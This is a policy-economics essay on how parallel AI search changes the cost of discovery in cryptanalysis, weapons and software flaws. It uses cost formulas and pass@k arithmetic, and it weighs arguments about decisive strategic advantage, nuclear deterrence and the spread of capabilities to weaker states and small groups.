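# How AI Changes the Cost of Discovery in Cryptanalysis, Weapons Development and Similar Fields

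## What a discovery costs and how parallel AI search changes it

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers, signatures and other cryptographic schemes. In cryptanalysis, weapons design and the search for flaws in widely used software, one technical discovery can change what a state or an armed group can do. Such discoveries have usually been expensive because skilled people had to work through many failed ideas to find one that worked. AI systems can now produce and try large numbers of ideas at once, and people disagree about how much cheaper this makes a usable capability and who stands to gain.

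Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000 in model usage. Human experts had missed it in two years of review over two official rounds.

That looks like a collapse in the price of discovery. Whether it is one depends on which part of the price fell.

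### The price of an attempt and the odds that it works

Suppose one attempt at a discovery costs *g* to generate and *v* to check, and yields a working idea with probability *p*, the hit rate. If every attempt has the same chance regardless of what came before, the searcher needs 1/*p* attempts on average. The expected search cost is therefore

(*g* + *v*) / *p*

If one idea in a thousand succeeds, and each idea costs $50 to produce and $50 to check, a discovery costs $100,000 on average. These are invented round numbers. Anthropic gives a total for HAWK but not the number of attempts. If AI makes ideas a hundred times cheaper to produce, *g* falls to 50 cents, but the average cost of a discovery falls by just under half, to $50,500, because each of the thousand ideas still costs $50 to check. The average cost falls to $1,000 only if checking also becomes a hundred times cheaper.

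| What changes | *g* | *v* | *p* | Expected search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50 | $50 | 1/1,000 | $100,000 |
| Ideas 100 times cheaper | $0.50 | $50 | 1/1,000 | $50,500 |
| Ideas and checks 100 times cheaper | $0.50 | $0.50 | 1/1,000 | $1,000 |
| Old prices, ideas 10 times likelier to work | $50 | $50 | 1/100 | $10,000 |

The effort needed to check an answer varies enormously between problems. As *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes, repeated attempts work especially well where a computer can judge the answer, for example by running tests on code or checking a formal proof. A computer could check the HAWK attack, because the code runs from start to finish and either recovers the secret or doesn't. Anthropic's other main result was an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. That attack needs far too much data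 for anyone to run it, so people had to check the reasoning. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when no good check exists, the usual fallback is to take the most common answer among the attempts. This doesn't work for the discoveries discussed here, because if only one attempt in a thousand contains the right idea, that idea won't be the most common answer.

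Checks can also be wrong. Suppose an automatic screen lets through one bad idea in a hundred. In a thousand attempts, about one idea is good and about ten bad ones pass with it, so only one apparent success in eleven is real. Someone then has to examine the ideas that pass. The screen is still a good bargain. If it costs 50 cents, never rejects a good idea, and only the ideas that pass get a $50 examination, the expected cost is about $1,550. Much of the practical gain from AI may depend on whether a field has a cheap screen.

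The same formula applies to whole projects. Anthropic puts the cost of its HAWK and AES attacks at about $100,000 each, not counting projects that failed. If one such project in five succeeds, the average cost per success is $500,000.

Cryptography offers a clear example of a search with a known hit rate. A cipher scrambles messages with a key, a secret string of binary digits, and anyone who holds the key can unscramble them. An attacker who knows no shortcut can use brute force, trying every possible key. A key of *n* digits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra digit doubles the work. Cryptographers state the strength of a scheme in bits of security, where *n* bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^*n* operations. A better attack lowers that number without changing the key's length. For a small version of HAWK, the new attack cut the expected work from 2^64 operations to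 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion operations a second, that reduces the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. The search for a key is mechanical, and computers have always done it. AI has reduced the work of finding the idea that shortens that search, and *g*, *v* and *p* describe the search for ideas.

### A thousand attempts at once

A human team tries ideas more or less in turn. With AI, anyone who can pay for the computing can start a thousand attempts at once. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which AI researchers call pass@k. For a thousand attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, that is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%, so more than a third of such searches find nothing. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts.

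Parallel search is faster than sequential search but costs somewhat more. A searcher who tries ideas one at a time can stop at the first success. With a limit of 1,000 attempts, that searcher makes 632 on average and, at the starting prices above, spends about $63,200 for a 63% chance of success. The parallel searcher spends the full $100,000 for the same chance. But if each attempt takes a day, the sequential search lasts 632 days on average and the parallel search lasts one. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) builds this trade-off into an economic model of AI-aided research. In the model, slow tests push researchers towards parallel work and fast tests towards sequential work, because with fast tests they can learn of a success before paying for the next test. A state that fears a rival will make the discovery first has an obvious reason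 to pay more for a parallel search.

Planning a search is also hard because nobody knows *p* in advance. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* points out that success rates on hard problems can be extremely small, which makes them difficult to estimate. A run of 1,000 failures happens 37% of the time at a hit rate of one in a thousand and every time at a hit rate of zero, so someone who has spent $100,000 and found nothing can't easily tell which of the two rates applies.

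All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model are not, because they share the same parameters and usually the same prompt. *AlignCoder* (2026) acknowledges this but still treats them as roughly independent. Suppose a model can never solve nine problems in ten and has a one in a hundred chance per attempt on the remaining problem. Its average hit rate is still one in a thousand, but a thousand attempts on a problem picked at random now succeed about 10% of the time instead of 63%. Ten thousand attempts do no better, because the extra copies fail on the same problems.

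*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for correlated attempts. If the successes of any two attempts have a correlation of *ρ*, then *k* attempts are worth about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. In the blind-spot example *ρ* is only about 0.009, yet 1,000 attempts are worth only about 100 independent ones. As *k* grows, the effective number levels off at 1/*ρ*. Shah and colleagues call the rule crude, and other patterns of blind spots with the same correlation do give noticeably different odds. But the rule does show that even a tiny correlation greatly reduces the effective number of attempts when *k* is large.

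Measurements on easier tasks are consistent with this. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) gave models three tries at writing programs for quantum computers. GLM 4.7 Flash's success rate rose from 25% with one try to 40% with three, compared with the 58% expected if the tries were independent. Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 85% to 88%, compared with an expected rate of more than 99%. Part of the shortfall arises because some tasks are harder than others, so these figures don't isolate the effect of similar guesses. The distinction matters little to someone with a single hard problem, who doesn't know beforehand whether the model can solve it. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, a less common design, also reports that repeated samples often fail in identical ways and that additional samples soon bring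 little improvement.

Training may make the problem worse. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 70% probability to the answer "yes" and 30% to "no". If training rewards it only for being right on a single try, its best policy is to answer "yes" every time, which makes a second attempt worthless. Someone searching for a discovery wants nearly the opposite, because an idea that experts missed is likely to be one that looked unpromising.

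Anthropic saw a version of this with AES. Early runs ended with output stating that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy left to find, and a thousand more copies with the same instructions might well have ended the same way. A researcher then told the model that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so don't try. The model rebuilt its search around new ideas, and the later runs made progress.

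So variety has a value of its own, and a searcher can get some of it by using different prompts, different models or more randomness in the output, though it is unclear how much. *UpSkill* trains a model to follow distinct strategies on request. This improved multi-attempt scores on school mathematics by about 3% for two models and lowered them for a third. The models were small and the problems easy, so the result is weak evidence about cryptanalysis.

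### Research as search, before AI

Economists modeled research as a search with a fee for each attempt long before machines could do the searching. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a set of closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it. He showed that the searcher can assign each box a reservation price that depends only on that box's fee, delay and possible prizes. The best plan is to open the box with the highest reservation price first, and to stop once the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

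The rule favours long shots more than one might expect. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop a process that will save it either 100 or 55, with equal odds, or a riskier one that has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The safer process costs less, takes half as long and has a higher expected payoff. Yet starting with the riskier one is slightly better (an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9), because the firm can stop searching if it succeeds and can still develop the safer one if it fails.

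When every box might hold the same prize, of value *R*, the reservation price reduces to *R* − *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of opening the box. The term *c*/*p* is the search-cost formula again, with *g* and *v* combined into *c*. An attempt is worth making whenever *p* is larger than *c*/*R*. For a prize worth $1 million, attempts at $100 each are worth making down to a hit rate of one in ten thousand, and attempts at $1 each down to one in a million. Cheaper attempts therefore make it worthwhile to attack problems that no research director would have funded, as well as lowering the cost of searches that people were already running. Weitzman acknowledged that his model omits, among other things, parallel search and boxes whose contents are correlated, the two features that matter most for copies of an AI model.

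Research prospects seem to get worse over time, unlike Weitzman's boxes, and *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) explains why. In Kortum's model, researchers draw new techniques at random, and a draw counts only if it beats the best technique so far. If the pool of possibilities stays the same, the chance that the next draw sets a record keeps shrinking, from one in 11 after ten draws to one in 1,001 after a thousand. A steady flow of improvements then requires ever more researchers. This matches what Kortum saw in the United States, where research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant.

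*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern across industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A tool that made every chip researcher 18 times as productive would have returned research productivity to its early 1970s level, after which it would have started falling again.

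This may not carry over to codebreaking. Researchers in Kortum's model keep improving the same goods, while cryptographers keep publishing new schemes whose easiest flaws have not yet been found. HAWK had been under official review for two years when the AI model found its weakness. Against AES, a standard since 2001, the AI model improved an attack on a weakened version but did not break the full cipher. A technique that breaks one cipher may well also show researchers where to look for flaws in related ciphers. Kortum acknowledged that an earlier version of his model, in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), ignored the possibility that one success improves the odds of the next.

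Agrawal and colleagues extend this tradition to AI, which they treat as a way to rank candidates. A drug company, for example, has an immense number of molecules to choose from and an expensive test for each. A predictive model assigns each molecule a probability of success, and the company tests them from most to least promising until one succeeds or the next probability is too low to justify the price of a test. Suppose only one of a thousand candidates works and each test costs $10,000. Testing in random order takes about 500 tests on average, or $5 million. If a model reliably ranks the working candidate in the top twenty, the company spends at most $200,000, even though each test still costs $10,000.

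The minimum cost that expensive checks set in the worked example applies to each test, and good predictions reduce the number of tests. A field with slow physical experiments can still gain a great deal from AI, provided it has the data to train a model that ranks candidates well. But the remaining tests still have to be run, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains may not arrive without heavy investment in testing capacity. In *Superhuman science*, the same economists show that better predictions can raise or lower the demand for tests, depending on the type of innovation. A good model rules out many candidates, but it also identifies others that had never looked worth testing. The economists also assume that a test never passes a candidate that doesn't work, which is a generous assumption for a complicated weapon.

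### Search as a share of the whole bill

A working idea is rarely a working capability. The capability cost, meaning everything someone pays before they have something usable, also covers final verification, production and fielding. If search makes up a share *s* of that total and becomes *k* times cheaper while nothing else changes, the total falls to

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of what it was. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, under the name of Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when they speed up one part of it.

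| Share of search in the total | Search 10 times cheaper | Search 100 times cheaper | Search free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.5% | 6% | 5% |
| 50% | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 90.1% | 90% |

*Remaining capability cost, as a percentage of the original.*

Search's share of the total cost matters far more than how much AI improves search. If search is a tenth of the total, making it a hundred times cheaper instead of ten times cheaper saves less than one additional percentage point, and even free search would leave 90% to pay. If search is nearly the whole cost, each further gain in AI noticeably lowers the total. A mathematical attack that runs on an ordinary computer is near the top of the table. A new explosive or missile, which must be manufactured and tested, is presumably much lower, though how much lower is an empirical question.

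The formula also implies that a group with a tenth of the money a capability used to cost can afford it only if search made up more than 90% of that cost, no matter how good the AI becomes.

*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a similar calculation for the whole economy by the economist Charles Jones. Mental work accounts for roughly a third of economic output, and in his framework automating all of it would raise output by only 50%. The share formula gives the same number. With *s* at one third and *k* infinite, two thirds of the cost remains, so the same money buys one and a half times as much.

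*AI in Science* instead treats scientific productivity as the product of four factors: finding a question, forming an idea, designing candidates and testing them. A tenfold gain in any one factor therefore raises productivity tenfold, without the floor shown in the table. This method suits research where a project must succeed at every stage, each with some probability. If a project's chance of getting a good design rises from 1% to 10%, ten times as many projects succeed. The share formula suits research where each stage adds to the total cost. Real programmes have both features, so the share formula alone probably understates the gain where most projects used to fail for want of an idea. Neither method allows for AI also making production and testing cheaper, which would lower the floor.

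### Three views of who gains

The rival positions on AI and discovery rest on different guesses about these quantities. One position is that AI search gives a decisive advantage to the developer or state with the best model, which has the highest hit rate and usually the most computing power, and so finds more, sooner. On this view, the hardest problems matter most, and a weaker model may have a hit rate of zero on them, in which case running more copies would not help.

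People who expect cheap discovery to spread to weaker states and small groups doubt that the gap is so absolute. If a weaker model has a tenth of the hit rate but each attempt, including checks, costs a tenth as much, the expected search cost is the same. Copying a finding after someone has made it may also cost almost nothing.

Others think both camps are arguing about a small part of the total cost. In their view, most capabilities still cost what they do because of testing, production and tacit knowledge (skill that people learn by practice and from each other, which documents don't fully convey), and making ideas cheaper changes little until those get cheaper too.

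Evidence can help decide between these views by answering three questions. The first is whether a weaker model's hit rate on hard problems is low or zero. The second is how long a discoverer can keep a discovery to themselves, and whether that lead lasts long enough to be worth anything. The third is how large *s* is in codebreaking, software and weapons once the other costs are counted.

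## The case that AI search gives the leader a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term for the most ambitious version of the first view. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". That is a very high bar. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating rivals may be much harder than threatening to destroy them. A state that can ruin its rivals but can't stop them from ruining it in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage by Bostrom's definition.

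Others argue more narrowly that a single invention could give the leader a decisive advantage. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) warned a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental tasks, might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His example was a system so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computer defences that its owner could disable the enemy's ability to hit back in cyberspace. Mitre works at RAND, a policy research organisation, and drew on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd.

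*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts such weapons into two tiers. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for example with next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn nuclear deterrence, for example with sensors that expose every submarine or a missile shield that stops any retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition.

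### From a better model to a decisive lead

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated that running a model of a given ability was getting about ten times cheaper each year, while the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year. A rival one year behind on the same path could then run only a twenty-fifth as many attempts as the leader, unless open-weight models closed the gap sooner. The leader could also run fewer attempts with a better model, which may be more useful on the hardest problems.

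The leader can also search many fields at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, given that ideas get harder to find and that researchers working in parallel waste some effort. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their cautious scenario far exceeds this, with research effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. But the allowance for experiments and equipment is a guess, and the result depends on it more than on anything else in the calculation. They expect the greatest speed-up in subjects like mathematics and computer science, where researchers can make progress by reasoning or simulation, which would favour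 codebreaking and software over missiles.

If technology advances ten times as fast as before, a one-year lead equals ten years of progress at the old pace. Hendrycks and his co-authors make a similar argument when they describe superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) as a way to speed up all later military innovation. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

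The comparison depends on the follower staying a year behind. If AI also makes rivals ten times faster at catching up, the lead shrinks tenfold too. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years. If its rivals had caught up ten times faster, that monopoly would have lasted about five months.

Secrecy helps the leader too. A mathematical discovery needs no factory or test site that a rival's satellites could photograph. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave a military example in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If a state suddenly became much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, Winter-Levy said, its rivals might not notice and so might not adapt.

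### One success in many fields

The last step is that the leader doesn't need to succeed everywhere. Suppose it searches *m* fields and has a chance *q* of finding a decisive breakthrough in each. If the fields are independent, the chance of at least one breakthrough is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

This is the pass@k formula again, with fields in place of attempts.

| Chance in each field | 10 fields | 50 fields | 100 fields |
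|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

*Chance of at least one decisive breakthrough.*

Someone who considers each candidate weapon far-fetched may therefore still have to accept that at least one of them will probably work. This is a good reply to critics who dismiss the proposals one at a time. But the probability that at least one works rises from about 10% to near certainty as *q* goes from 0.1% to 5%, and people's estimates of *q* for wonder weapons can easily differ by that much.

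Success in one field is also probably not independent of success in another. If the leader uses the same model everywhere, the model's weaknesses will affect every field. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is too weak to find a decisive breakthrough anywhere, and otherwise it has a 2% chance in each field. The average chance per field is still 1%, but the chance of at least one breakthrough in 100 fields is now 43% instead of 63%, and it can't exceed 50% however many fields are searched.

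Research in different fields also has to share the same computers. If a field's chance of success is small and proportional to the effort spent on it, splitting a fixed budget across 100 fields gives each of them a hundredth of the chance, and the total hardly changes. Spreading the effort helps when more attempts in a single field would add little to the chance of success there. In the earlier blind-spot example, a thousand attempts on one problem have about a 10% chance of solving it. Spreading those attempts evenly over ten equally useful problems gives a 48% chance of solving at least one, provided the model's blind spots are independent across problems. So a state that would accept any of many weapons can search much more efficiently than one that needs to break a particular cipher.

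### From a breakthrough to an advantage

The value of *q* has to account for more than the discovery itself. A discovery gives its owner an advantage only if it works at the scale of a real conflict, the owner can deploy it before rivals notice, and rivals have no easy way to counter it. Neither of Anthropic's results on HAWK and AES meets the first condition, because HAWK was only a proposal and nobody can run the AES attack in practice.

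These conditions can greatly reduce the odds of a decisive discovery. Suppose a search of 20 fields has a 20% chance of a striking discovery in each. The chance of at least one is then 98.8%. If each of the three conditions holds half the time, given that the earlier ones do, *q* falls to 2.5% and the chance of a decisive discovery to about 40%. If each holds one time in ten, the chance is about 0.4%. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree that AI will produce many striking discoveries and still disagree sharply about whether any will be decisive.

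History gives some reason to expect the conditions to be hard to meet. Mitre told the Senate that a state's ability to adopt a new technology has usually mattered more than being the first to invent it. But in a video that accompanied his testimony, he said the US government should still look for possible routes to a wonder weapon.

Rivals who notice in time may try to sabotage the leader's project as well as build defences. Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe the strategic monopoly most vividly, expect states to threaten sabotage against any AI project that seems close to giving its owner dominance, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that this stand-off would be dangerously unstable if AI projects became very hard to sabotage by hacking or other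 covert means, because states could then threaten only missile attacks.

### Disarming a nuclear power

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the argument. A state is very difficult to dominate if it can still destroy its enemy's cities after a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. In the interview, Lalwani named three ways to take that ability away. The attacker could destroy all of the state's nuclear weapons at once in a "splendid first strike", cut the links between its leaders and their forces, or build missile defences able to stop its retaliation.

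AI's most obvious contribution would be finding hidden targets such as submarines, which are hard to detect because the ocean is vast, radar barely penetrates seawater, and the boats make very little noise. An AI system could combine faint signals from sonar, instruments that sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that may pick up wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines it found.

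The attacker would have to find all of the defender's missile submarines, though, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. A system with an independent 95% chance of tracking each of ten submarines would track all ten only about 60% of the time. The defender can lower those odds cheaply, for example by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

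Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. These are easier to find with AI, because states already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than analysts can examine, and photographs from military parades would help to train a model to recognise the trucks. An attacker wouldn't need each truck's exact location, since it could bombard a small enough search area with nuclear weapons. But the country hiding the trucks can put netting over roads, build decoys and drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI. In a crisis, it could also shoot down the satellites.

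Missile defence looks even less promising for the attacker. A defender has under 30 minutes to track and hit warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI might help to tell warheads from decoys, but its developers would need data on the decoys, and rivals could mislead them by falsifying missile tests. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a city.

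That leaves command networks, about which Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least certain. AI-aided hacking might delay an order to retaliate long enough for the attacker to find more of the launchers. But the attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without seeming to start a war. Cutting the network might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order a response if the country has been destroyed.

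The many-fields calculation works against the attacker here, because it must now succeed at everything. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six requirements for a disarming strike:

- preventing a launch on warning, before the attacking warheads land
- destroying the submarines
- destroying the mobile launchers
- destroying the silos
- stopping any missiles that survive
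- overcoming leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all

If an attacker had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of the six requirements, it would have only a 53% chance of meeting them all. To have a 95% chance of meeting them all, it would need about a 99% chance on each. The real requirements overlap, which helps the attacker. The same radar satellites could look for both submarines and trucks, and better missile defence would allow for more mistakes elsewhere.

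Pimpale nevertheless thinks a large AI lead could make such a strike realistic. In his view, the obstacle has always been expense, and by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. He applies this to the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it $10 million, the side building interceptors loses. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the side building interceptors wins. A leader could then fill space with tens of thousands of interceptors and watch the oceans with satellites, and its rival could no longer restore the balance by building more missiles.

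But the example works only if interceptors become a hundred times cheaper. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would bring an interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile it stops. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult on his own figures, which come from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of their spending, and the remaining 31% to 51% goes on making and launching the products. If AI made research and administration free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that some of this drop would follow, because the price of specialised parts consists largely of design and testing, and that defence products have even more paperwork to automate.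 That is plausible, but it makes his forecast depend on cheaper production as well as cheaper research.

His plan would also lose the advantage of secrecy, because rivals can see satellites and interceptors going into orbit years before the system is ready. Winter-Levy thinks such visible projects would probably give rivals time to respond. Pimpale acknowledges that a lagging state could expand its arsenal, sabotage the leader's AI programme or seek a treaty, though he doubts the leader would agree to one.

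Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that there could be dangerous periods. In their account, the outcome depends on whether AI creates new threats faster than the states under threat can adapt. If AI went from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, the leading state might find a way past its rivals' defenses before they knew there was anything to counter. Even then, its president would have to risk the country's survival on a system that nobody could test in advance. A president who trusted the system might still refuse to attack, as American leaders did when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

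On present evidence, easier discovery alone looks unlikely to let the leader disarm a major nuclear power. The leader would also need to build a great deal of hardware, or make a discovery that nobody has yet described. Hendrycks and colleagues include such "unknown unknowns" among their possible superweapons, and arguments about known sensors and decoys can't rule them out.

### Advantages short of domination

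An advantage can be very valuable without being decisive. Suppose AI helped a state destroy 90% of an enemy's 300 missiles before launch. The remaining 30 could still devastate the attacker, so most academic strategists conclude that the improvement hardly matters. But American policy has long been based on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty and that a state able to limit its losses can make more credible threats. Better sensors can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on what leaders would be willing to accept.

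Reading a rival's encrypted messages would give the leader another partial advantage. The messages could reveal plans and negotiating positions, and help the leader search for submarines and launchers. But reading them wouldn't stop a missile, and the rival could cut off access by changing ciphers, which is why wartime codebreakers guarded their successes so closely.

Such advantages have limits against a nuclear-armed opponent. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the stronger side cannot dictate in either case on matters that the weaker one considers vital. But most states have no nuclear weapons, and against one that also lacks an ally willing to use them on its behalf, dominance below the nuclear level might be close to decisive.

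Belief in a decisive advantage can also be dangerous, whether or not the advantage exists. A state that fears for its deterrent may disperse its launchers, let lower-ranking officers order a launch or reduce radio traffic that an enemy might intercept, and each of these makes an accident more likely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race driven by hopes of a lasting first-mover advantage would itself endanger the United States. It recommends investing instead in resilience and in ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants had to recommend a US government response to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that the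 government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

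## The case that cheap discovery spreads to weaker states and small groups

Most states and nearly all small groups have never been able to assemble a team of expert cryptographers or weapons scientists, because such a team costs a great deal before it finds anything. Ten specialists who each cost $200,000 a year need $10 million over five years, so a group with $100,000 would run out of money in under three weeks. That group can now spend the money on attempts by an AI model instead. People who expect cheap discovery to spread think that many more states and groups can now search, and that this matters more than the leader's head start.

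Anthropic's AES result gives them some support, since neither of the researchers who checked it was a cryptographer.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the best-known account of what could go wrong if dangerous abilities spread. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

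In that condition, governments have little capacity to stop people before they act, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require global cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1, "easy nukes":** a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual can devastate civilisation with it.
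- **Type-2a, "safe first strike":** powerful states can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, for example because whoever attacks first wins.
- **Type-2b, "worse global warming":** a great many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation.
- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets":** a technology has a hidden danger, and people cause a catastrophe by accident. (Strangelets are hypothetical particles that some people feared a physics experiment might create.)

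Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability matters most for small groups. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal placed between sheets of glass. Governments might have had to ban glass, metal or sources of electricity. Finding the idea would be almost all of the work needed to gain such a weapon, so a small group could build one if AI made the idea easy to find. Real nuclear weapons also require enriched uranium or plutonium, so an easily found idea would not be enough to build one.

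The danger then grows with the number of groups that have the ability. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one group uses it that year is about 1% with ten groups and 63% with a thousand. But if each group's chance is one in 100,000, the risk with a thousand groups is only about 1%. Nobody knows the chance per group for a weapon that doesn't exist, so people who agree about how fast abilities spread can still disagree about the danger.

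Bostrom also defines devastation narrowly, as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. A broken signature scheme would do far less damage than that. He wrote that proving the hypothesis was not a primary purpose of his paper, and the argument about AI and discovery needs only the weaker claim that many states and groups could gain abilities that do serious harm, even if they don't threaten civilisation.

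### Cheaper computing helps followers and leaders

Falling costs help stronger actors as well as weaker ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper AI training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance.

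In their model, an investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) computing operations, and better algorithms turn those operations into more performance:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and a small group spends $1 million, and each dollar buys ten times as much effective training each year as the year before. After three years the small group can train a model as good as the leader's original one. By then the leader, on the same budget, can still do a thousand times as much effective training as the small group. In practice leaders have also raised their budgets. Pilz and colleagues cite a thirtyfold rise in AI companies' investment between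 2013 and 2021.

Which effect matters more depends on how much a better model would still add. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements made little difference and everyone else could catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Similarly, once a model can find a particular flaw in a cipher, a better model adds little against that cipher, although it may find flaws in other ciphers that the weaker model can't. The access effect therefore matters most to a group that needs one particular ability, while the performance effect matters most to a state that wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

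The small group in the example had to train its own model, but it could skip the three-year wait if someone else trained a model and published the parameters.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without the developer seeing what they do. The developer's safeguards are also much weaker, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that these users can get around them. The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a small group must wait for a search tool that nobody else controls.

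Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, uses another general index. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, although Mozilla is an advocate of open models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills, and published the results in July 2026 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

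| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | January–September 2025 models | Cyber tasks | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
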